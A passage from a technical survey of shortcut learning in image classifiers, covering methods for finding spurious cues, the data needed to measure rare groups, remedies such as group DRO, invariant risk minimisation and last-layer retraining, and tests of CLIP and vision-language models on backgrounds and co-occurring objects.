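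Most of the process is automatic, but a person still has to choose which concepts on the list to test and obtain suitable pictures. BEE can't find a cue that no caption mentions, such as a camera trace or the patches of sky that were enough for Carter and colleagues' network. It also misses cues that are related to any of the classes, because its filter is designed to remove them. Moayeri and colleagues found that 63.8% of their spurious features were core features of some other class, like the car body in pictures of wheels. In a driving dataset with a class for traffic lights, BEE would never report that a detector used traffic lights to recognise pedestrian crossings.

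### Mapping several patterns at once

A single cue can appear in different places in different images, and an average heatmap blurs these places together. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam et al., 2026) separates them by comparing three models. The first is the model under investigation. The second is a reference model, trained for the same task on data in which the suspected attribute is roughly balanced across the labels. The third is trained to predict the attribute itself, such as whether a bird's background is land or water.

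For every test image, the program makes a heatmap from each model, lays a grid over it and ranks the cells by brightness. Call the three rankings u for the investigated model, w for the reference and v for the attribute model. The program removes from u and v whatever a linear fit on w predicts, which leaves the remainders r(u|w) and r(v|w). The shortcut score for the image is

corr(r(u|w), r(v|w))

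A high correlation means that the investigated model focuses on the same image areas as the attribute model, in ways that the task alone doesn't explain. The cells that contribute most to this correlation form a shortcut map. Swapping the roles of v and w gives a map of the areas relevant to the task. The program then sorts the maps of all test images into recurring patterns, usually eight.

In the celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair and the suspected attribute was sex. The task maps were brightest on the hair, and the shortcut maps were brightest on the lower part of the picture, which contained clothing and background. On chest X-rays, the shortcut maps highlighted the breast shadow or areas below the lungs. The patterns also helped to locate errors. The model misclassified nine of the ten images most typical of one pattern in the celebrity photographs. Of those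 ten images, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair.

This method takes more human work than the other two. Someone has to name the attribute, label it in every image and assemble balanced training data, so the method can show where a suspected shortcut operates but can't discover an unnamed one. It also has the weaknesses of heatmaps. When Achara and colleagues masked the areas marked by the shortcut maps, the gap between the best and worst groups didn't consistently shrink, and on Waterbirds it grew. They warn that masking can itself introduce a distribution shift. Suppressing the marked areas inside the network while amplifying the task areas generally did reduce the gap.

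### What deleting part of an image can prove

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, examined the deletion of cues more closely. They used Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two misleading cues, the background and a second object. For each image they made a matching one without the cue and ran both through the same network. At one layer, they overwrote the original image's internal values at the cue's location with those from the cue-free image, then let the network finish. They repeated this for each layer in turn and calculated

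W = (original score − score after overwriting) / (original score − score of the cue-free image)

A value of 1 means that overwriting undid the cue's whole effect, and 0 means that it changed nothing. In 86 to 93% of the cases, W fell to a low level partway through the network and stayed there. The median point at which this happened was between 57% and 66% of the way through. By then, the cue's influence had spread to values elsewhere in the network, so overwriting the values at its original location undid little of its effect.

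This is partly because each layer of a convolutional network mixes neighbouring locations, and many vision transformers collect information in a summary unit that has no location in the picture. The paper's subtitle says that classifiers keep using visual cues "after they are removed", but in this experiment the network had processed the cue before the researchers overwrote anything.

Wang and Lu also removed cues from the image itself. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 75.8% to 85.7%, but accuracy on images where the cue agreed with the label fell from 98.1% to 93.0%. The predictions still differed from those for a clean image without the cue. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means as different as the prediction for the original image, the difference was 0.36 on Waterbirds and 0.41 on UrbanCars. An ordinary classifier receives only the edited image, so the remaining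 difference must come from its pixels. Either part of the cue remained, or the edit left marks of its own.

These results affect how an engineer should test for the amber-light shortcut. Deleting a truck's lamps from a picture may leave their glow on the road, so an unchanged answer doesn't rule out the shortcut. If the answer does change, the grey patch left behind may be responsible. The engineer can check this by putting a patch of the same size elsewhere on the truck, much as Rosenzweig and colleagues pasted random patches for comparison. Using two photographs of the same truck, one with its lights on and one with them off, avoids both problems. If the engineer instead blanks out a region late in the network, seeing no effect is weak evidence against the shortcut, because the cue's influence may already have moved outside that region.

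### How many frames a rare combination needs

Once a search has suggested a cue, someone has to measure how much harm it does, and rare combinations make this difficult. Suppose that a vehicle with its hazard lights on at night appears in one frame out of 10,000. To see 100 examples, a tester needs on average

100 / (1/10,000) = 1,000,000 frames

The number of examples varies by chance, so a tester who wants to be 95% sure of getting at least 100 examples needs about 1.17 million independent frames. A test set of 10,000 frames has a 37% chance of containing no examples.

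However, frames from a video aren't independent. A camera recording 30 frames per second produces a million frames in a little over nine hours. A vehicle that stays in view for ten seconds appears in 300 of them, so all 100 examples could show the same vehicle. To see 100 different vehicles at this rate, the tester would need 300 million frames, or nearly 2,800 hours of driving.

Even 100 independent examples give only a rough measurement of a model's accuracy on a group of vehicles. If the model gets 90 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. If it gets all 100 right, it could still plausibly fail on up to 3% of vehicles in the group.

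All of this assumes that someone has labelled the hazard lights, because a tester can't calculate the group's accuracy otherwise. Say the model is right on 99% of the million frames, which leaves 10,000 errors. The 100 frames with hazard lights at night might include none of these errors or 100 of them, so the group's accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Overall accuracy hardly helps, because getting all 100 frames wrong lowers it by only 0.01 percentage points.

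Labelling a million frames by hand at two seconds each would take about 556 hours. A second model could search for hazard lights first. If it finds 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other frames, people have to check only about 10,100 frames, which takes less than six hours. But the frames the second model misses are likely to be the darkest or most distant ones, where the first model may also do worst, so its measured accuracy could be too high.

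Labelling every attribute in advance isn't practical, since just 20 yes-or-no attributes, such as rain, darkness and hazard lights, define more than a million combinations. Testers can stage a chosen combination instead of waiting for it to occur, as Feldman and colleagues did with a parked car and a set of emergency lights, or generate pictures of it, as Boreiko and colleagues did with repainted cars. For both approaches, someone must first think of the combination.

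## Attempts to remove a known shortcut from bird and car classifiers

Once engineers have identified and labelled a cue, they can try to train a model not to use it. Researchers have tested many such methods on the Waterbirds dataset because its makers chose the bird and the background of every picture.

### The four groups in Waterbirds

The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, put about 95% of each kind on its usual background. After standard training, a ResNet-50 scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. That average is only 2.3 points above the 95.0% that a rule using only the background would score on data with these proportions.

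In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained the smaller ResNet-18 on a nearly identical copy of the dataset. Their test shows the same birds on both backgrounds, so any difference between a class's two groups comes from the background alone.

| Group | Training images in the original | Accuracy, usual training set | Accuracy, balanced backgrounds |
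|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99% | 98% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 78% | 98% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 46% | 84% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 91% | 83% |

Moving the waterbirds from water to land halved the network's accuracy on them, which is direct evidence of a shortcut. The last column comes from a network trained on the same number of pictures, but with half of each kind of bird on each background. The background had almost no effect on this network's accuracy. However, accuracy on waterbirds on water fell from 91% to 83%, presumably because the network could no longer use the water to identify birds that were hard to recognise.

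### Balancing the groups and minimising the worst loss

Few engineers can collect a balanced dataset from scratch, but they can balance the one they have. The simplest way is to throw away pictures until all groups are as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 training images. The alternative is to keep every picture and minimise the average of the four groups' losses:

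(1/4) Σ_g (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; (xᵢ, yᵢ))

The inner sum runs over the n_g images in group g. With this weighting, one waterbird on land counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. But the experiments with blond hair showed that extra weight has little effect on an image that a large network has memorised.

Sagawa and colleagues proposed group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which replaces the average over groups with the maximum:

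min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; (xᵢ, yᵢ))

The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it can't exceed the largest of them. A model with a low worst-group loss therefore keeps a low average loss however common each group becomes. In practice, training uses all the groups but gives each a weight that grows while that group's loss is high.

Group DRO didn't work well with the usual settings. The network fitted every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the loss was close to zero in all four groups and there was little left to minimise. Sagawa and colleagues then kept the network from memorising the images, either by penalising large weights 10,000 times as strongly as the default or by stopping training early.

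| Setting | Standard training, average / worst group | Group DRO, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |

Under standard training, the same restrictions greatly reduced accuracy on the worst group. A network that can't memorise every image has to get some wrong, and errors on the rarest group add the least to the average loss because that group has so few images. Preventing memorisation therefore helps only if the loss function also gives extra weight to the rare groups.

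With the strong penalty, group DRO was still 15.4 points less accurate on new pictures of the smallest group than on training pictures of that group. For the largest group, the gap was 1.0 point. Sagawa and colleagues suggest adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training pictures in the group and C is a constant to be tuned. This term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land, the smallest group, as for landbirds on land, the largest, so training concentrates on the smallest group even when its measured loss is already low.

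### Looking for a rule that holds in every environment

Group DRO requires a background label for each training picture. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) instead label each picture by where or under what conditions someone collected it, and call each source an environment. In their thought experiment, cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and their shape is the same in both countries, unlike the link between cows and grass. Engineers usually shuffle all sources together before training, which removes the information about how these links vary between sources.

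The practical version of their method minimises

Σ_e [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], evaluated at w = 1

Here Φ is the network's output, Rᵉ is its average loss in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The number w multiplies the output and is fixed at 1. The gradient of Rᵉ with respect to w shows whether scaling all the outputs up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. If a rule is equally reliable everywhere, the same scale suits every environment and the penalty is zero.

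Suppose, with invented numbers, that an amber light identifies warning signs correctly 92% of the time in one city and 98% in another, while shape identifies them correctly 93% of the time in both. A rule that uses the light with 95% confidence is overconfident in the first city and underconfident in the second. Its losses in the two cities add up to 0.397, compared with 0.507 for the shape rule, so standard training selects the light rule. The penalty adds 0.0156 times λ to the light rule's loss and nothing to the shape rule's, so the shape rule has the lower total once λ exceeds about 7.

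If the light were right 95% of the time in both cities, neither rule would incur a penalty and the method would choose the light. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows more generally that the method can fail when the training environments are not diverse enough to identify the right rule. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves, for a simplified model of the data, that a network can incur almost no penalty and follow the right rule on almost all the training data, yet behave like a network trained the standard way on most data from a sufficiently different environment.

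Waterbirds is a poor test for this method because it is a single environment with one fixed proportion of exceptions. Researchers would first have to split it into parts with different proportions, which again requires knowing the backgrounds. A fleet of cars that records in many cities would already have suitable labels in the city names, although hazard lights may be equally rare in every city.

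### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, leave most of the network alone. Their method, deep feature reweighting, works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data in the standard way.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the features computed by the earlier layers into scores for each class.
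3. From pictures held out of training, take all those in the smallest group and equally many from each other group.
4. Run these pictures through the frozen network and fit a new last layer to the resulting features. This is ordinary logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat the fit ten times with different random selections from the larger groups, and average the weights.

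The fitting takes minutes and has only one setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues compared their results with published scores for the other methods.

| Method | Images that need group labels | Waterbirds, worst group / average | Blond hair, worst group / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.9% / 98.1% | 46.9% / 95.3% |
| Groups cut to equal size | Training and validation | 89.1% / not given | 85.6% / not given |
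| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% / 93.5% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation only | 92.9% / 94.2% | 88.3% / 91.3% |

Standard training scored well above the 60.0% here that Sagawa and colleagues measured with the same type of network, so differences of a point or two between the three remedies mean little. The main advantage of last-layer retraining is that it needs far fewer labels.

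All the remedies lower average accuracy. The two common groups, which show birds in their usual surroundings, make up 95% of the data, so their combined accuracy can be estimated from the average. It must have been at least 98% with standard training and about 94% with last-layer retraining, which means that errors on these groups at least tripled.

The method can only reweight features that the frozen network already computes, so its success suggests that the network had learned to recognise birds but gave too much weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by showing networks birds on a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds data had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on normal test pictures and 93.7% on grey ones. A network trained without any exceptions scored 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on grey pictures reached 95.5%.

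These networks had an advantage because they started from weights trained on ImageNet, which has dozens of bird classes. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with an easy digit on top and a harder picture below. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of cases, a new last layer could classify the harder picture almost as well as a network trained on that picture alone. When the digit always matched, this still worked for coats and dresses but much less well for cars and trucks. A network that relies too heavily on the simple cue can therefore fail to learn the core feature well enough for a new last layer to use it.

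Retraining only the last layer also isn't enough to stop a network from relying on texture. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on the repainted pictures of Geirhos and colleagues. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of answers that followed shape rose to only 34%, compared with 81% from training the whole network. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1%.

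### Cars with two shortcuts

Waterbirds has only one planted shortcut, so researchers can't use it to test how suppressing one shortcut affects others. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, which has two. Each picture has a car in the middle, a background and a second object on the right. The network must classify the car as urban, such as a hatchback, or country, such as a pickup truck. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and independently 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds, such as forest roads, and country objects, such as cows, at the same rates. Both cues are therefore misleading in only 0.25% of the training pictures.

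The last three columns below give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for cars with an unusual background, an unusual object or both. The average is weighted by how common each group is in training.

| Method | Cues with labels | Average accuracy | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
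| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining | Background | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
| Groups cut to equal size | Background | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Groups cut to equal size | Object | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
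| Groups cut to equal size | Both | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |

When both cues were misleading, a classifier with standard training was right 28.4% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Such a low score is understandable because each cue favours the wrong answer by 19 to 1, and together they favour it by 361 to 1. Even if a network combined the evidence perfectly, the car's body would have to be more than 99.7% reliable to outweigh both cues.

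Every method that had labels for only one cue made the model more dependent on the other. Once the background no longer predicts the label, relying on the object reduces the training error more, so training increases the weight on the object. These methods all improved accuracy on cars where both cues were unusual, but that group is tiny. Cars with only an unusual object are 19 times as common, and group DRO with background labels lowered accuracy on them from 86.4% to 69.1%.

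Labelling both cues largely solved the problem for group DRO but lowered its average accuracy by six points. With both cues labelled, cutting the groups to equal size left only about 1% of the training pictures, and average accuracy fell to 71.1%. Each further cue doubles the number of groups, so this approach soon leaves too few pictures to train on.

Some methods try to avoid the need for group labels by inferring the groups from the errors of a partly trained network. Li and colleagues found that the inferred groups depend on when training stops. After one pass through the data, the network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. EIIL, which uses the inferred groups to create environments for invariant risk minimisation, reduced reliance on the background when the groups were inferred after one pass, and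 on the object when they were inferred after two. In both cases, it increased reliance on the other cue.

Li and colleagues' own method trains several last layers on one shared network. One layer trains on pictures with swapped backgrounds, another on pictures with swapped objects, and a separate classifier sets how much weight each layer gets for a new picture. Accuracy fell by only 5.9 points when both the background and the object were unusual. The method needs no shortcut labels on individual pictures, but someone must name each shortcut in advance and be able to edit it in the pictures.

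### A watermark taken for a carton

Li and colleagues found a shortcut in ImageNet that nobody had added deliberately. Many training pictures in the class "carton" have a Chinese watermark across the middle, with the name of a carton factory or a contact person, but none of the validation pictures of cartons do. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 48% of the validation cartons, compared with an accuracy of 76% over all classes.

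To test the cue, the researchers put a transparent watermark on every validation picture. It was the Chinese word for "shortcut", so the wording differed from the training watermarks. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, while its accuracy over all classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across the 19 models in the main comparison, accuracy on cartons rose by an average of 26.7 points and overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7. Accuracy on cartons rose for all 19, which included convolutional networks and transformers, some trained with labels, some without and some on captioned web pictures.

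The improvement on cartons is better evidence of the shortcut than the fall of nearly 27 points in accuracy. A watermark across the middle of a picture also covers part of the object, which can cause errors unrelated to cartons. ResNet-50's average score for "carton" rose by only 7.6 percentage points across all the pictures, too little to account for the fall. Covering part of a carton should make it harder to recognise, so the improvement on cartons must come from the watermark.

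Li and colleagues also report that suppressing one shortcut on ImageNet strengthens others. For example, training on repainted pictures increased the watermark's effect on cartons from 30 to 36 percentage points. This is much weaker evidence than the UrbanCars results, because ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so a six-point increase amounts to three pictures.

### When there are only eight exceptions

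The blond-hair data contain more than a thousand exceptions, and even Waterbirds has 240. Delzer and Bender wanted to know which remedies still work with far fewer. In most of their tests, as in the one with red squares, each rare group had only eight training images and two validation images. They compared group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods from research on explaining networks, a field that seldom tests its methods against the other two:

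- P-ClArC finds the direction in a network's internal values that corresponds to the cue, then adds a step that removes this component from every image.
- RR-ClArC uses the same direction but retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.
- CFKD uses an image generator to change each picture slightly until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered picture joins the training set with its old label.

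For example, if brightening the background changes the network's prediction for a dark square, CFKD adds a dark square on a bright background to the training data, which lacks such exceptions. Delzer and Bender gave the other four methods the true group labels. The scores below are accuracies averaged over the four groups.

| Task and misleading cue | Uncorrected | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
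|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smile; opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair; sex | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast, one rare group | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

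CFKD came first in six of the nine tests and second in two more. Last-layer retraining, which had done well on Waterbirds, often changed almost nothing. In most tests, the network had already memorised the 32 images that Delzer and Bender used to refit its last layer, so the loss was near zero from the start. They took these images from the training set to give every method the same data, although Kirichenko and colleagues recommend held-out images. Last-layer retraining came second on the follicle data, which had 93 images per group that the network had not fully memorised. The method failed elsewhere because it lacked new exceptions to the shortcut, so these results are no reason to reject it where an engineer can collect such images.

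Having so few validation images in rare groups also made it hard to choose the best version of a model. With two images in a group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a search through many settings will find some that get both right by luck. This affected RR-ClArC most because it has many settings and small changes to them had large effects. Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically by clustering heatmaps. They got usable labels in only five of the nine tests, and in the celebrity photographs the clusters reflected background colour instead of sex.

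CFKD's lead needs qualification. Bender led the work that introduced it, and in these tests the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. In practice, a person would have to judge the altered pictures. This is easy for smiles, but in the failed cancer test neither researcher could tell what was wrong with the pictures. In that test, CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%.

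### Neurons that respond to both the cue and the object

If a network stored a shortcut in a few neurons, an engineer could remove it by deleting them. Le and colleagues looked for such neurons in networks trained on Waterbirds and on photographs of skin lesions. In the skin data, coloured patches appear next to nearly half of the benign lesions but no malignant ones. When the researchers pasted patches beside malignant lesions, a ResNet-18 recognised only 37% of the lesions as malignant.

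They gave each neuron in the layer before the output a spurious score. For each image, they made a heatmap of the neuron's response, kept only its brightest area and calculated

(part of the bright area that lies on the cue) / (whole bright area)

The score is the average over 50 images. In the skin network, scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons scoring above 0.7 consistently responded to the patch, and those below 0.2 to the lesion. Neurons in between responded to the patch in some images and to the lesion in others. Vision transformers had no clear set of patch neurons.

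Disconnecting the neurons with spurious scores above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch from 37% to 40%. Last-layer retraining raised it to 71% and set 80% of the last layer's weights to zero, but the average spurious score of the neurons still in use barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. The method had combined the neurons differently without removing the information about patches. If a later update refitted the last layer on unbalanced data, the shortcut could return.

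Le and colleagues also tried deleting connections throughout the network that were unnecessary for classifying images outside the benign-with-patch group. Patches then made little difference to the network's answers, but accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%, evidently because some of the deleted connections had helped to recognise cancer.

Mixed neurons may be partly an artefact of blurry heatmaps, in which a bright area can spill over from the lesion to the patch. But the loss of accuracy on patch-free lesions doesn't depend on heatmaps. Deletion can still help. PruSC, which learns which connections to remove throughout the network, raised accuracy on the worst group from 37% to 73% and lowered the average spurious score to 0.18.

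### Repairing the hazard-light group

In the amber-light example, each class of 5,000 had 250 exceptions, which were signs with unlit beacons and vehicles with hazard lights on. Suppose the engineer adds 4,500 crops of vehicles with flashing hazard lights. The table gives the accuracy of a model that makes the best possible use of light and shape, where shape still indicates the correct class 93% of the time.

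| Group | Original data | Hazard-light vehicles added | Unlit signs added as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs, beacon lit | 100% | 93% | 93% |
| Signs, beacon unlit | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| Vehicles, hazard lights off | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Vehicles, hazard lights on | 0% | 93% | 93% |

The first addition fixes the errors on vehicles, but the model now misses 7% of the signs with lit beacons, or about 330 of the 4,750. These are the blurred and distant signs that it used to identify by their light. It also still misclassifies signs with unlit beacons, because a crop without a light is 19 times as likely to be a vehicle. To fix those errors, the engineer has to add about 4,500 unlit signs too, which makes the model less accurate on vehicles without hazard lights. A real network might get better at recognizing shape once the light stops helping, which would reduce these losses, but training can't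 restore an outline that the camera didn't record.

The model may also start relying on another cue. Height in the picture is a likely one, because signs usually stand high beside the road and vehicles sit low on it. A model that relied on height could misread a breakdown truck's roof beacon close to the camera, or a warning sign on a low trailer. The added pictures can also introduce a new cue. If the engineer films all the hazard lights in one car park at night, the model may learn to treat dark tarmac as evidence for "vehicle". Filming in varied places would help, as placing the painted glow at random did for Caracetamol.

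To check whether the model has switched to relying on height, the engineer needs labels for both height and light, which makes eight groups. If 5% of vehicles appear high in the picture, independently of their lights, only 12 or 13 of the original 5,000 vehicles are both high and flashing. Delzer and Bender's networks had about as few exceptions, so the engineer would have to stage more such scenes and keep some of them out of training.

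## Whether larger pretrained models still take shortcuts

Staging scenes for every pair of cues soon becomes impractical. An alternative is to start from a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, in the hope that its training data was varied enough to keep it from relying on accidental cues.

### The case for scale and language

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which matches pictures with phrases. To classify a picture, a program uses CLIP to compare it with one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a polar bear", and picks the closest. CLIP therefore needs no labelled examples of the task.

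The variety of images on the web should weaken many accidental correlations. Some show polar bears in zoos or cartoons, so snow predicts the caption less well than it would in one photographer's collection. Captions also contain more information than labels. "Polar bear on grass" names the animal and the ground separately, while the label "polar bear" could refer to anything the pictures have in common.

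*From What to How* (2025) reported that CLIP resisted spurious visual cues better than linear classifiers, and that larger versions of CLIP did better than smaller ones. Moayeri and colleagues found that CLIP's robustness dropped significantly when they used ImageNet labels to train a new last layer on its frozen image features. Because the features were frozen, the new layer must have learned from the labels to rely on ImageNet's cues.

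The background still affects CLIP's accuracy. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that, on the Waterbirds dataset, CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds shown on water but only 70.1% of those shown on land. CLIP was more sensitive to the background than CLIPpy, a modified version, even though CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs and CLIPpy on 12 million.

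### Animals in uncommon surroundings

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test for the cues that CLIP itself learns. They collected 300 to 800 recent photographs of each kind of animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then ran a small CLIP model and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal, covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 photographs in the backgrounds where the model was most accurate and 5,926 in those where it was least accurate. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

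The table shows results for some of the other models. The last column is the error rate in uncommon surroundings divided by the error rate in common ones.

| Model | Training data | Common | Uncommon | Gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 72.9% | 48.7% | 24.2 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 1.8 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
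| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion filtered pairs | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, labels only | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 | 1.7 |

Training ViT-B/16 on five times as much data of the same kind barely changed the gap. Wang and colleagues report that larger networks and carefully filtered data narrowed it considerably, even after adjusting for each model's overall accuracy, and they see both as promising.

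The largest CLIP model makes less than half as many errors as the smallest one in the table, but errors fell in both kinds of surroundings, and the largest model is still almost twice as likely to misclassify an animal in unusual surroundings as in usual ones. Scale has made the model better at recognising animals but has not clearly made it less dependent on the background.

The ImageNet network did better, but Wang and colleagues chose the animals and backgrounds on which a CLIP model failed, which biased the comparison against CLIP. Earlier tests that favoured CLIP had the opposite bias because their designers targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet networks.

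Wang and colleagues also tested whether training with captions reduces CLIP's reliance on backgrounds. They fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object, each of which appeared on its own background colour 80% of the time. Some captions named only the object and others named the colour too. Neither kind made the model noticeably more robust than standard training did. They also proved, for a simplified model, that CLIP's training matches captions to backgrounds when the two are strongly correlated and the background signal is large. Even when a caption names the background, the training does not penalise the model for using that background to recognise the object.

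### How much of the gap comes from the background

An animal in an unusual place may also be harder to see or in a different pose, which could lower accuracy even if the model ignores the background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used a method called OCCAM to mask out the surroundings before classifying the object. For some strong CLIP models, the accuracy gap between usual and unusual backgrounds on CounterAnimal stayed almost the same, at around 10% for one and 6% for another. Background reliance therefore can't be the only cause of the gap in these models.

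In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) reached a similar conclusion by sorting CLIP's errors by type. Their program groups similar patches of an image, hides one group at a time from CLIP's summary unit and measures how far the match with the predicted label falls. They counted an error as background-driven if the important patches lay mostly outside the animal. Only 6.2% of errors in common surroundings and 7.3% in uncommon ones met this definition. About 60% were confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar labelled as a cheetah.

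This sorting probably undercounts the influence of the background. If CLIP calls a polar bear on grass a brown bear, the important patches will be on the bear, and the program will count the error as a confusion between similar animals, even though CLIP might have answered correctly if the bear had been on snow.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore also changed the backgrounds. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image generator to place each object in 20 settings, producing 33,000 pictures. The accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points lower on these pictures than on the originals. Some classes lost almost nothing, while others lost more than 50 points. The generator may have damaged some objects, so the loss may not all be due to the background.

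The most important result for driving is that the background caused a larger share of errors when the objects were shrunk. The accuracy of the best of 18 models fell from 65.2% to 39.3%, and the share of its errors caused by the background rose from 15.9% to 30.4%. For ViT-bigG, one of the largest models, that share rose from 17.8% to 32.7%. Distant pedestrians and road signs are also small in the frame, and the surroundings are more useful to a model when the object itself provides little information. Larger models were more accurate on small objects, but the background caused about the same share of their errors as it did for smaller models.

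Agarwal and colleagues credit filtered training data with reducing reliance on the background, though their results are mixed. Filtering was associated with a lower share for ViT-L/14, but the highest share, 50.7%, was for a ViT-B/32 trained on the filtered DataComp collection.

### Fire hydrants that aren't there

Newer vision-language models join an image encoder to a language model so that they can answer questions about a picture. *MM-SpuBench* (2024), an early test of such models, covered nine kinds of spurious cue, including colour, lighting and relative size, and found that the models still relied on them.

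*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) automates the search for cues. GPT-4 suggests up to 32 things that often appear near an object, such as a road near a fire hydrant. A detector then finds the images with the strongest and weakest signs of each cue, and the program prompts the model under test with three versions of the question whether the object is present. The researchers report the cue with the largest effect. The table shows how often the models answered "yes" on COCO, using the 100 images with the strongest signs of the cue and the 100 with the weakest. A later revision of the study added Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026.

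| Model | Object present, cue present | Object present, cue absent | Object absent, cue present | Object absent, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Relying on the surrounding scene causes Llama-3.2 to miss some real hydrants and to report others that don't exist. It recognised hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse, and it reported nonexistent hydrants seven times as often in streets as in unrelated scenes.

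Picking the largest of many effects exaggerates its size, although the effects were also larger than in a random baseline. Hosseini and colleagues warn against using the numbers to rank models. Qwen3.5 looks better than Qwen2-VL here, but its recognition gap on ImageNet was larger, at 13.8 points compared with 6.7. The models are fairly small (the Qwen3.5 version has nine billion weights), so the results don't show how the largest current systems behave.

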